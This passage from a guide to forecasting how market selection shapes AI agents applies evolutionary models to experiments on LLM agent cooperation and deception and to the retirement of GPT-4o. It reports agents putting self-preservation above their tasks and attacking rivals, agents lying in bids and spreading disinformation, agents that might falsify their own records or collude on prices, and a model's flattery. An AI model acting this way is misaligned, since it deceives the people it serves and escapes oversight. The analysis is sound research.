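An expansion can also affect how well agents work as a group. Johnson (2026), *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, tested groups of seven agents that repeatedly chose whether to use a shared resource, such as a set of charging points. The resource had room for between one and six of them, and it overloaded if more tried to use it at once. When it overloaded, the agents that tried to use it lost a point and those that held back gained one. Otherwise, the agents that used it gained a point and those that held back lost one.

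Johnson compared five designs in groups of seven agents. In the simplest, each agent decided by an independent weighted coin flip. The most sophisticated combined a mix of small language models with learning from results and a mechanism for forming factions. When the resource had room for fewer than about half the agents, the simplest design caused the least overload. When it had room for four or more, the two most sophisticated designs did best, with almost no overload when room was plentiful. The crossover was also near one half in groups of 11 and 15.

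However, the simplest agents had an advantage because Johnson set their coin to the ratio of capacity to population, and the language-model agents had neither number. With room for two of seven agents, each coin-flipper tried to use the resource with probability 2/7. By direct calculation, the coin-flippers would overload the resource 32% of the time with room for two and 36% with room for five. Scarcity therefore barely affects their performance, and the reversal comes almost entirely from the sophisticated groups, which do badly when room is scarce and well when it is plentiful.

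Johnson advises a city with seven electric cars and two charging stations to use identical, cheap software. That could work if a planner knows how many cars and stations there are and sets the software accordingly. The advice is less useful in an open market, where nobody controls how many agents enter. Johnson also cites a related test in which larger commercial models did worse than small ones in the same kind of game, so better models alone may not solve the problem.

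The agents adjusted their behaviour, but nobody copied the successful ones, so the experiment does not show which design would spread. Individual agents can score well even when the group does badly. When the resource had room for only one agent, those that followed their own model's forecast won 84% of rounds in the faction-forming group, although the resource overloaded in about 92%. Given the scoring rule, they probably won by holding back while others crowded in. Copying them would reduce that crowding, so their advantage would depend on how common they were.

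The risk for a forecaster is that the ratio of capacity to agents changes after developers have chosen a design. During an expansion, there may be enough capacity for sophisticated agents to share it smoothly. If the agents then multiply faster than capacity, the same design could start to cause overloads.

### Signs that expansion is ending

The advantage can shift before growth stops. In the worked example with fixed capacity, the frugal type starts to gain share after 5.6 months, but the fast type keeps growing until about month 8.4, from 65 copies to 82. Anyone who waited for the fast type to lose users would notice the change almost three months late. The earlier sign is that agents with low running costs begin to grow faster than those that are quick to install or copy.

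Other measurements can confirm the change. New agents take a growing share of their use from rivals, and fewer customers are buying their first agent. Makers spend more to win each customer, free plans become less generous, and prices fall towards running costs. If compute is the limiting resource, its price rises or waiting times lengthen even while demand for agents stays strong. Once growth stops, break-even price matters more than speed, as in any saturated role.

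A slowdown may be temporary, because expansion can restart when new data centres open or when a wave of failures leaves the surviving agents with more customers than they can serve. In Abreu and colleagues' experiment, the fast growers did best when each day began with most of the bacteria gone. Fast-growing agents could likewise return after a crash if some survive or someone has kept their code.

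Scarcity can also change what agents do without changing which agents exist. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) simulated a world where language-model agents needed energy to survive. When energy was scarce, some agents put self-preservation ahead of their assigned tasks and even attacked competitors. If agents become more aggressive after a boom, a forecaster should compare the same agents before and after it. If each agent has become more aggressive, the agents are responding to scarcity, and the aggression may disappear when resources return.

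## Account for agents whose success depends on other agents

Hadfield and Koh point out that an agent's value to one buyer can depend on which agents other buyers have bought. Some agents may work best with others of the same type, just as a messaging app is more useful when friends have it too. Others may earn most by exploiting a rival type, and so do well only while that rival is common. A forecaster who tests such an agent only against today's mix of agents may misjudge how well it will do once the mix changes.

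### The replicator equation

Fitness is frequency-dependent when it changes with how common each type is. The usual model of this is the replicator equation:

rate of change of x = x(f − f̄)

Here x is a type's share of the population, f is its growth rate, and f̄ is the average growth rate of all types. If a type grows by 10% a month and the whole population by 4%, the type's share rises by about 6% of its current value each month. When copying is error-free, the equation is the continuous form of the Price equation's selection term. With frequency dependence, f changes with x.

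Suppose agents work in random pairs and pass data to each other. Each agent gets a payoff of 1 for the job. It can also check its data before passing it on, which lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2.

| | Partner checks | Partner doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Careful agent earns | 2 | 0 |
| Careless agent earns | 3 | 1 |

If a share x of agents are careful, careful agents earn 2x on average and careless agents earn 1 + 2x. Careless agents always earn 1 more, so they take over from any starting mix. Average earnings fall from 2 when all agents are careful to 1 when all are careless, even though the better-paid type spreads at every step. Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma.

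Types that do better when rare settle into a stable mix, as the bacteria in still broth did. If each type does better when it is common, there is a tipping point, and the starting shares determine which type wins. Two kinds of agent would compete this way if each could read only its own message format.

### Anonymous groups of four and 64

Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied this kind of dilemma in larger groups. In their public goods game, each agent has one unit per round and either keeps it or contributes it. The contributions double, and the group shares the result equally. In a group of n, an agent that contributes its unit gets back 2/n, which is 0.5 in a group of four and about 0.03 in a group of 64. An agent therefore earns more in that round by keeping its unit, whatever the others do. But if everyone contributes,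 each agent ends the round with 2 units instead of 1.

They also used a collective-risk game, in which every agent receives 2 units if at least half the group contributes, and a shared-resource game, in which agents harvest a stock that regrows. In the shared-resource game, restrained agents take half as much as greedy ones. If every agent is greedy while the stock is full, the stock never recovers.

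Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, all inexpensive models, wrote the strategies. Some instructions specified a collective strategy, using words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial", and others specified a selfish one. Each model described a strategy in ordinary language and then turned it into a program. It did this 512 times for each combination of instruction and game, for a total of 9,216 programs. Games lasted 20 rounds. The programs had access to the number of other agents that had cooperated in earlier rounds, but not to which ones.

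Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users, each with a model and an instruction. In every generation, each user's agent played four games in random groups. The user then looked at one other randomly chosen user, and was more likely to copy that user's model and instruction if they had earned more. Users also occasionally switched at random. The table shows averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations, in 100 runs of each game and group size. Welfare is 0% when the group earns the lowest possible total and 100% when it earns the highest.

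| Game | Group size | Users with the collective instruction | Welfare | Most common choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 40% | 65% | Gemini, selfish (27%) |
| Public goods | 64 | 11% | 4% | GPT, selfish (65%) |
| Collective risk | 4 | 18% | 57% | GPT, selfish (38%) |
| Collective risk | 64 | 9% | 23% | GPT, selfish (80%) |
| Shared resource | 4 | 56% | 91% | Gemini, collective (43%) |
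| Shared resource | 64 | 19% | 15% | Claude, selfish (38%) |

These changes came from selection between agents, because the programs stayed fixed and only the users' choices changed the shares. Without selection, random switching would have kept the collective share at about 50% on average. Selection therefore worked against the collective instruction in five of the six cases, including the public goods game with groups of four, and favoured it only slightly in the sixth.

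Welfare of 23% in the collective-risk game is about what a group of 64 would score if nobody ever contributed (24%), so it can't be read as a better result than the 4% in the public goods game. A group with no contributors scores above zero because zero is the worst outcome, in which the group falls one contributor short of the threshold and wastes what the others gave.

Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups did better because of group selection. By chance, some groups of four consist entirely of agents with the collective instruction, and those groups earn a lot. But the results barely changed when each agent played 16 games per generation instead of four, which should even out such luck. The programs' reactions to one another may matter more. In a group of four, one agent that stops contributing can easily lead the other three to stop too, so it has a reason to continue. In a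 group of 64, the others would hardly react.

An agent's instructions are also a poor guide to its behaviour. In the public goods game, all-selfish groups of Gemini strategies still achieved good welfare, while all-selfish groups of GPT strategies achieved close to the minimum. When Willis and colleagues made users four times as sensitive to differences in earnings, the share of users with collective agents in the shared-resource game fell from 56% to 12% in groups of four. Yet welfare rose from 91% to 94%, because 87% of users had switched to selfish Gemini agents, which manage a shared stock well in small groups. A forecast based only on the agents' instructions would have predicted that the stock would collapse.

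Willis and colleagues call their analysis "structural rather than predictive" because it describes where the shares settle, not how fast. Under their rule, a user copies a peer with the same payoff half the time. If the peer's payoff is higher by a tenth of the possible range, the probability is 52.5%. If selfish agents always had that advantage, their share would take about 44 generations to rise from 50% to 90%. That would be ten months if users compared results weekly, or 44 years if they compared them yearly. The model also leaves out brand loyalty and the cost of switching, which would slow the change further.

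### Repeated dealings and reputation

Cooperation has a better chance when the same two agents keep meeting. Suppose two agents from the data-checking example have an 80% chance of working together again after each job, so they do five jobs together on average. A reciprocating agent checks its data on the first job, then does whatever its partner did on the previous job.

Two reciprocating agents earn 10 each over the five jobs, and two careless agents earn 5 each. When the types meet, the careless agent earns 7 and the reciprocating one earns 4. If a share x of the population is reciprocating, reciprocating agents earn 4 + 6x on average and careless agents earn 5 + 2x. Reciprocating agents therefore gain share when they make up more than 25% of the population and lose it when they make up less. With ten jobs per pair, the threshold would be only 11%.

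Experiments with language models show a similar dependence on the starting mix. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) had four models write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma of 1,000 rounds. Populations of 12 agents then went through a Moran process, in which more successful agents are more likely to replace others with copies of themselves, until only one type was left. The table averages the results for twelve combinations of model and prompting style, each with 500 runs.

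| Aggressive agents at the start | Takeovers expected from chance alone | Takeovers without errors | Takeovers with 10% of moves reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 12 | 33% | 13% | 29% |
| 8 of 12 | 67% | 42% | 65% |

Without errors, selection worked against aggressive agents even when they began as the majority. This effect nearly disappeared when a tenth of moves were reversed at random, probably because reciprocating agents can mistake a partner's error for betrayal and retaliate. Real agents also misread messages and miss deadlines, so a forecast based on error-free tests would overestimate cooperation.

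Zúñiga Bolívar notes an apparent conflict with the bleaker results of Willis and colleagues, and leaves open whether different selection rules or population sizes explain it. Anonymity may explain much of it. In a repeated game between two agents, each can punish the other for not cooperating, but an agent in an anonymous group can only stop contributing, which also hurts the members that cooperated.

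Reputation can replace repeated meetings if agents know how a new partner has treated others. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, tested this with populations of 12 agents that never met the same partner twice. In each round, a donor chose how much to give, and the recipient got twice that amount. The donor could see what the recipient had given in the previous round, and up to two earlier donations in the chain. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived. New agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote modified versions, and the cycle continued for ten generations.

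Cooperation evolved in three of five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but not with GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Flash. GPT-4o agents grew less generous in all five runs, and several Gemini populations became more cooperative and then collapsed. In the three successful Claude runs, first-generation agents donated an average of 50%, 53% and 54%, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. This is consistent with a tipping point in early generosity, but even if early generosity made no difference, the successful runs would have the three highest averages one time in ten by chance.

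Selection and copying may both have contributed to these changes. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they could not rule out such a mutation bias. Unlike Pilgrim and colleagues, they ran no control without selection. The donor-game agents also knew that the best half would survive, so they could plan for selection.

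The 2024 cooperation ranking is a poor guide to current models. OpenAI's GPT-4o was the least cooperative of the three models in it, but the company's GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four that Zúñiga Bolívar tested.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of supporting cooperation. Six models played four social dilemmas and were told to maximise their own points. On a scale from 0% (everyone defects) to 100% (everyone cooperates), average earnings were 7% in single games and 59% when the same agents met repeatedly. When partners changed but agents could see a record of one another's recent moves, average earnings were 32%. They were 23% when that record also covered earlier partners' dealings.

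They then applied the replicator equation for 1,000 steps, so that models with higher earnings gained share. This nearly eliminated cooperation in single games, where earnings fell from 7% to 2%, but made it almost universal in repeated games, where earnings rose from 59% to 99%. These results were calculated from payoffs measured in only three trials of each match-up, and they do not cover the reputation games. They still show why a forecaster needs to know whether agents will meet again before predicting that competition will make them selfish.

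### Learning to mislead

In two widely cited experiments that appear to show competition selecting for deception, the change came from learning within one agent. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) had two agents bid for a contract. Each had a private profile of its true abilities, costs and deadlines. GPT-4o, acting as the client, chose a winner based on the bidders' public statements, and a second copy compared those statements with the profiles. A bidding agent rewrote its own instructions only once, after a single session.

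The table averages the results for six models whose instructions neither allowed nor forbade deception.

| | Before rewriting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Bids won | 6% | 37% |
| Sessions with at least one false claim | 88% | 94% |
| Turns containing deception | 48% | 63% |

Deception became more frequent, but the agents had already been making false claims in 88% of sessions when they were winning few bids. Some of their later success therefore probably came from arguing better rather than from lying more.

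Ying and colleagues also asked agents to favour honesty when rewriting their instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro then won every bid, but it made more than five false claims per session, compared with about four after rewriting without guidance. It did make them in fewer turns. Because this guidance didn't make the agent honest, the result doesn't show how a truthful bidder would have done.

Ying and colleagues describe deception as an evolutionarily stable strategy, which means that once it is common, no rare alternative can displace it. Their experiment did not test this. No agent copied another or left the market, and they did not introduce a few honest bidders into a population of deceptive ones to see whether the honest bidders gained share.

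One of their results is relevant to selection. They took strategies that agents had developed in one scenario and tried them in nine new ones. Qwen's deceptive strategy won every time, while its honesty-guided strategy won 67% of the time. If companies copied successful prompts from one another, a prompt that worked in many kinds of bid would have more chances to spread.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts that would win over an audience. For each product, candidate or news story, 20 simulated people chose between two messages, and training made the model more likely to write the kind they preferred. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. This too was learning, because training changed each model's weights and no model lost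 customers to another.

El and Zou report large relative increases in harmful content, but many of the absolute changes are small. The table shows results from the second version of the training for three of the cases they measured. The win rate compares the trained model with the untrained model, so 50% would mean no improvement.

| | Win rate | Harmful messages before | Harmful messages after | Relative change |
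|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, misrepresentation in sales | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14% |
| Qwen, disinformation on social media | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% | +189% |
| Llama, disinformation on social media | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% | −29% |

In a separate test, people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), so its pitches would probably win real customers. But if it replaced the untrained version everywhere, only about three more pitches in a thousand would be misleading. Even that increase is doubtful, because El and Zou ran their automated detector three times and the trained and untrained models scored the same in two of those runs.

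The rise in Qwen's disinformation is much more convincing, because the three runs gave closely matching results. The rise was smaller, at 77%, when El and Zou described the simulated audience by age, income and similar facts instead of by short biographies. With this demographic audience, average disinformation in election messages did not change, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. Populist rhetoric and misleading sales claims increased on average with both audiences. The behaviour a model learns to please an audience therefore depends on the audience, and it isn't always dishonest.

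Learning of this kind can produce the variation that selection later acts on. If a company wins customers because its deployed model has learned to mislead, rivals may copy the company's methods.

### When honest agents gain share

The client in the bidding arena had no record of earlier bids and never learned whether the winner kept its promises. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) describes a simulated used-car market where buyers had more information. Twelve sellers dealt with twelve buyers over 50 rounds, and buyers rated sellers after each purchase. One owner controlled some of the sellers, which advertised poor cars as better ones.

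When three of the twelve sellers were deceptive, they together took less than 5% of revenue, so an honest seller earned on average over six times as much as a deceptive one. When nine were deceptive, they took 10–17%, and an honest seller earned roughly 15 to 27 times as much. The simulation did not include selection, because no sellers copied the successful ones. If they had done so in proportion to revenue, honesty would have spread, and its advantage would have been larger when honest sellers were rare.

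Profits may have differed less than revenue if poor cars were cheaper to supply, and each setting had only three runs. Deception also reduced trade because buyers rejected more listings, making about ten bids a round with three deceptive sellers and six with nine. Ratings favour honest sellers only to the extent that buyers act on them, and these buyers did so inconsistently, even though deceptive sellers' ratings fell to between 0.4 and 0.5 while honest sellers' stayed nearly perfect.

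Checking can also help honest agents. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) simulates a market in which a seller can attach a warrant to a claim about quality. A buyer can pay to challenge the warrant, and a seller caught in a false claim forfeits the income from the sale and pays a penalty.

But how often buyers check depends on how common lying is. Suppose a challenge costs $1 and wins the buyer $10 if the claim is false. Buyers profit from challenging only when more than 10% of claims are false. If lying becomes rarer than that, they stop checking, and lying becomes profitable again. False claims would therefore tend to hover around 10% rather than disappear. If a challenge cost 20 cents, the level would be about 2%.

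Choosing partners can protect careful agents even when they are rare. In the data-checking example, suppose agents find a partner of their own type for a share r of their jobs and take a random partner for the rest. Careful agents earn 1 more than careless agents on the matched jobs and 1 less on the random jobs, so they spread if r is above one half, however few there are at the start. Agents that can refuse unreliable partners are more likely to reach that level than agents that must work with the partners a platform assigns.

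Agents need records of other agents' past behaviour to choose well among them. Hadfield and Koh warn that AI agents might erase or falsify their own records. More complete records are not always better, because buyers may crowd towards a few agents with long, favourable histories. A new honest agent would then struggle to gain market share, however well it performed.

Cooperation between agents can also harm people outside the arrangement. Hadfield and Koh describe how a supplier could sell competing companies agents that together keep prices high. Such agents would be worth more to each company as more of its competitors used them, so they could spread quickly once they were common. Repeated dealings and public records would also help them, because each agent could see when another cut its price and respond.

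## Identify traits that persist without being favoured

A trait can be common among agents even though no buyer would miss it. A forecaster who assumes that competition favours every common trait may wrongly expect such a trait to spread further, or to survive a change that would remove it. Four causes can keep a trait common without direct selection for it, and each needs its own check.

| Why the trait stays common | How to check | What could end it |
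|---|---|---|
| Competitors do not differ in it | Look for a rival that lacks it | A new rival without it |
| It comes with a trait that buyers favour | Change one trait and hold the other constant | A design that separates the two |
| Switching is costly | Watch customers who have to switch anyway | Cheaper switching |
| A developer or loyal users keep the agent alive | See how the trait does in agents that nobody protects | The protectors give up |

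When all rivals have a trait to the same degree, the selection term of the Price equation is zero, whatever buyers think of the trait. A feature list can mislead by omitting differences in degree. For example, one coding agent may ask permission before every deletion and another only once per project, and buyers may well care about that difference.

Wrong answers became the norm in the arithmetic market that charged for text because the agents that gave short answers also gave wrong ones. If one of the agents had been both brief and accurate, the inaccurate agents would have had no advantage over it.

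Many firms run over 90% of their work on a single model, which could be because they are satisfied with it or because switching is difficult or expensive. When a supplier closes, its customers have to switch whichever product they choose next. For example, when Roo Code closed, a forecaster could have checked whether its users preferred successors with custom modes, to test whether that feature had persisted without being favoured.

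A developer may keep an unprofitable agent running to avoid a quarrel with its customers. If the agent's traits are disappearing from similar agents that must make money to stay in use, they probably survive in this one because the developer protects it.

A trait may also be common only because selection hasn't finished removing it. According to *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, the pattern among firms at any one moment may differ from the one selection would eventually produce, because firms take time to open, fail and change. A forecaster needs repeated counts to tell a stable trait from one in slow decline.

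### When slow change is an advantage

In 1984 the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman proposed an explanation for why organizations seldom change their basic structure. Customers and investors prefer organizations that deliver reliably and can account for their decisions. To do both, an organization has to keep the same roles and routines day after day, and the habits that make this possible also make the organization hard to change. Selection should therefore favour structural inertia, meaning resistance to changes in core features such as mission, lines of authority and main technology.

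Hannan and Freeman said an organization has high inertia when it reorganizes more slowly than its surroundings change, so even one that changes can have high inertia. They also argued that reorganizing the core is dangerous even when the new structure would be better, because the organization gives up proven routines and for a while is as fragile as a new firm.

In *The evolution of inertia*, Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll (2004) formalized the argument. They proved that, under their assumptions, median inertia rises over time in a population that no new organizations enter. Selection for inertia is stronger when an organization is intricate and when its structure is opaque, so that managers can't foresee where a change will lead.

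Suppose a market has 100 makers of agents and no newcomers. Half keep their basic design and fail at a rate of 10% a year, while the other half redesign repeatedly and fail at 20%. After five years about 46 makers remain, and 64% of them are makers that kept their design. If all of those makers' agents have an old-fashioned menu that the others dropped, the share of makers with the menu has also risen from 50% to 64%, even though no customer chose an agent for its menu.

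This complicates the distinction between spreading and persisting. In this example, slow change spreads, and the menu spreads with it because the two traits are correlated. A forecaster can test whether the menu matters by looking for slow changers without it. If they survive as often as those with it, only the slowness is under selection.

It is uncertain how far this applies to AI agents, because new ones arrive constantly. OpenAI's models have not slowed down in the way Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* predicted after users protested against the replacement of GPT-4o in August 2025. The article argued that ChatGPT, with 700 million weekly users, would have reason to change more slowly, like Google Docs, which seemed to add about one feature a year because users hate change. But OpenAI lists a version of GPT-5.1 dated November 13, 2025, and ChatGPT dropped that model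 on March 11, 2026. Under OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, organizations whose work relies on an older model can keep using it for a limited period.

### Family trees on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a website where developers share AI models and modified versions of them. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analyses 1.86 million models there and builds family trees from tags that name the model a new one derives from. The tree of IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, contains 147 models across five generations. The original has 18 direct offspring, only two of which have offspring of their own.

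Each model has a short record of its licence, languages, task and other labels, which Laufer and colleagues treated as a rough equivalent of DNA. They turned each record into a list of numbers, one per term, based on how often the term appeared and with more weight for rare terms. They then compared pairs of records by cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b)/(|a| |b|)

Here a and b are the two lists, a · b is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and |a| and |b| are the lists' lengths as vectors. The result is 1 if the lists have the same proportions and 0 if the records share no terms. Compressed copies and add-ons seldom have descendants, so this part of the study covered only fine-tuned models, which developers make by training an existing model further.

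Models from the same family resembled each other much more than random pairs did. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent were, on average, more alike than either was to the parent. Random changes would have produced the opposite, because each sibling would have differed from the parent in its own way. Laufer and colleagues infer that changes are frequent and tend to go in the same direction. Labelling could account for some of the resemblance between siblings, because their records share a tag naming the parent, which the parent's own record lacks.

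They then followed individual traits from parent to child:

- **Licences.** About 15% of 320,065 children had a different licence from their parent. Changes ran mostly from restrictive or commercial licences, such as those of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, towards permissive ones such as Apache 2.0 and MIT. A single ordering of the 20 commonest licences matched the direction of 84% of the changes, compared with about half if the changes had been random.
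- **Languages.** Base models often list many languages, while their descendants list few, and most often English.
- **Model cards.** These documents describe a model and its risks. A child's card was on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derived models had cards with wording such as "automatically generated".

Some of the licence changes may break the original terms. Gemma's licence, for instance, requires anyone who passes on a modified version to include the agreement. Laufer and colleagues hypothesise that pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of legal action, and that the drift to English reflects a large market for English-language products.

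A consistent direction doesn't establish either of them, because comparing parents with their children measures the transmission term of the Price equation. The selection term depends on whether models with permissive licences have more descendants than other models, which the study did not test.

Suppose that in each generation one in ten copies of restrictively licensed models switches to a permissive licence, that nobody switches back, and that all models leave the same number of copies. After ten generations the restrictive share will have fallen from 100% to 35% without any selection. Now suppose that restrictively licensed models leave 20% more copies than the others, at the same rate of switching. Their share will settle at 40%, even if it starts at 10%. In that case it will rise even though every recorded change of licence is from restrictive to permissive.

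The model cards show how the copying process itself can spread a trait that nobody prefers. The "automatically generated" wording appears on fine-tuned models and add-ons but not on merged or compressed ones, which Laufer and colleagues attribute to the software developers use to make each kind. The software inserts its template whether or not anyone prefers a short card. Laufer and colleagues also warn that changes to the website's forms affect what developers report, so a trend in the records may not reflect a change in the models.

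A forecaster could use the same records to look for selection by comparing how many descendants models of similar age and size have under each licence. Selection isn't needed to explain why 85% of children kept their parent's licence, since people may have had no reason to edit it.

### The users who protected GPT-4o

Wu (2026) calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days from its release on May 13, 2024. Its history after GPT-5 replaced it shows how long users who reject a replacement can keep a model available.

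| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 7, 2025 | GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o in ChatGPT, without notice |
| August 8, 2025 | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promises to restore GPT-4o for subscribers |
| August 12, 2025 | GPT-4o is back in the menu for all paying users |
| January 29, 2026 | OpenAI announces the retirement |
| February 13, 2026 | GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT |
| April 3, 2026 | Business and education customers lose it in their customised chatbots |
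| October 23, 2026 | Scheduled end of the earliest version for developers |
| January 14, 2027 | Scheduled end of the two remaining text versions for developers |

Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, recorded the August events as they happened. The October date comes from 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), and the other later dates come from OpenAI's notices, including *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. In February 2026, developers lost only one version of GPT-4o, the one that had tracked the version in ChatGPT, although the headline of VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* could be read as meaning they lost them all.

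OpenAI (2026) said it had restored GPT-4o because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to other models, and because they preferred its conversational style and warmth. It said it was retiring the model because newer models now offered a better personality and adjustable warmth, and because only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

In internal meetings, officials gave the further reason that they had found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain and wanted to move users to safer alternatives, according to *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by To Vima. A California judge had just consolidated 13 lawsuits over ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone else. The public and internal reasons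 are compatible, but a forecaster who relied only on the announcement would have missed the effect of legal risk.

Much of GPT-4o's earlier dominance probably persisted because it was the default. Willison notes that many people didn't switch because the menu of models was confusing. But the fall to 0.1% exaggerates how little users liked GPT-4o. By then, only people paying at least $20 a month could use it, and they had to select it again for each new chat. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could use it.

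The campaign to keep the model was small but persistent. Wu collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag #keep4o, written by 6,270 accounts from August 2025 to March 2026. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers 1,482 English posts from the first nine days. About 13% described dependence on the model for work, which makes switching harder, and about 27% described attachment to it. Neither sample includes people who moved to another product without posting about it, so both probably overstate loyalty among users in general.

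Some of these users were also selecting for a trait. Of the 22,879 posts in Wu's collection that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust or an emotional bond and 31% cited its style or the quality of its answers. A bond with one model protects only that model, whereas a preference for a warm style can benefit any agent with that style. OpenAI says the feedback shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, so the demand for warmth influenced GPT-4o's successors even though GPT-4o is no longer in ChatGPT.

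Users may be wrong about which trait they are defending. Protesters called the newer models cold and robotic. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested such complaints by comparing generations of GPT models, and concluded that empathy had not changed. If that is right, the protesters were reacting to something else.

Warmth may also have come with flattery. To Vima's report traces both the popularity and the harm to GPT-4o's tendency to build emotional connections, often by mirroring and encouraging its users. OpenAI had trained updates on millions of comparisons in which users picked the answer they preferred. A researcher could test the link directly by raising the warmth setting on one of the newer models, asking the same questions, and counting how often the model endorses a false belief. If the count doesn't change, developers can keep the warmth and remove the flattery.

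VentureBeat reports a critic's argument that the campaign was itself evidence of the problem, because GPT-4o was so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement. If that is right, protection and selection overlap, since the trait that pleased users also led them to defend the model. They kept it in ChatGPT for about six more months, but OpenAI still decided when to retire it.

Some users have tried to escape that control. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes people who set up their own versions through the developer service. 量子位 reports that in October 2026 a campaigner asked OpenAI to publish the retired model's weights. Publication would change the forecast, because a few enthusiasts with a rented server could then keep exact copies running for as long as they liked.

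### When a persistent trait begins to matter

A trait that makes no difference today can determine which models survive after conditions change. A model's licence may matter little while enforcement is rare. If a court began to enforce the original terms, companies would have to drop models whose developers had changed the licence without permission, and licence labels that had drifted for years would start to affect which lineages grew. Sparse model cards would also start to matter if large buyers demanded full documentation.

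The population can respond faster if the useful trait is still common. Suppose a few agents ask before deleting files, and buyers are indifferent to this. After a widely reported accident, buyers start to prefer these agents, and their use grows 20% a month faster than use of the others. If they made up 5% of use before the accident, they will reach half in about 16 months. If they made up only 0.1%, it will take about 38 months. If the trait had vanished, selection could not spread it until somebody built it again.

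A maker that survived calm years by leaving its design alone may be unable to add the feature in time, so the habit that selection favoured becomes a handicap. A forecaster should therefore record rare and apparently useless traits as well as common ones, and note which makers could change quickly.

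## Build and test a forecast

A forecast about selection should name a trait, the direction and size of its change, and a result that would prove the forecast wrong. The example below uses an invented market and made-up figures. The agents in it review code by reading a programmer's proposed change and commenting on possible faults before the change takes effect.

### A market for code review

Forty agents of similar size serve 2,000 software companies. Each company uses one agent at a time, and about 500 companies choose a new one every quarter.

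Programmers notice an agent's false alarms within minutes, but they may not discover the faults it misses until months later, if ever. Each agent's system prompt sets how sure it must be before it comments. Requiring more certainty makes the agent quieter, so it annoys people less but misses more faults. The forecaster expects companies to move towards quiet agents, which would make missed faults more common even though nobody wants them.

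| Part of the forecast | Entry |
|---|---|
| What passes on | System prompt and choice of model: exact until the next update, loose when a maker forks a rival's agent |
| Who decides | Engineering managers at the customer companies |
| Margin | Saturated role: new agents recently took 80% of their use from rivals |
| Fitness | Growth in customers over a quarter, relative to the average agent |
| Variance in fitness | 0.09, a standard deviation of 0.30 |
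| False alarms per review | Average 2.0, standard deviation 0.5 |
| Planted faults missed | Average 30%, standard deviation 10 points |
| Prediction for four quarters | Selection cuts false alarms by about 0.4 per review and raises missed faults by about 5 points |
| Refuted if | Selection raises missed faults by less than 2 points |

The predicted sizes come from a regression of last year's growth on both traits and price. With the other traits held constant, an agent one standard deviation above average in false alarms grew 20 percentage points less per quarter. An agent one standard deviation above average in missed faults grew only 2 points less, because few customers check. The two traits have a correlation of −0.7, and price is unrelated to either. Lande and Arnold's formula then gives the quarterly shift in missed faults:

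−0.02 + (−0.7) × (−0.20) = +0.12 standard deviations

That is 1.2 points a quarter, or 4.8 over the year if these relationships hold. Missed faults rise even though customers mildly dislike them, because customers dislike false alarms much more.

With this variance in fitness, selection could move a trait by at most 0.30 standard deviations a quarter, or about 12 percentage points a year for missed faults. A rival forecast that competition alone would double missed faults to 60% within the year would therefore be too high.

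Makers will also install better models, which the forecaster expects to cut missed faults by 6 points. The overall rate of missed faults would then fall from 30% to about 29%, even though selection was making reviews worse. To separate the two effects, the forecaster tests every agent on the same planted faults at the start of each quarter. At the end of the quarter, the forecaster recalculates the average using the old scores and the new customer numbers. The change from the starting average is the selection term. The transmission term covers updates and any difference between a fork and the agent it came from.

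### Allow for luck

Luck in the companies' individual choices would typically move the average by only about 0.3 points over the year, because there are so many companies. The small number of agents matters more, because the quiet agents may happen to have better sales teams or some other source of growth unrelated to either trait.

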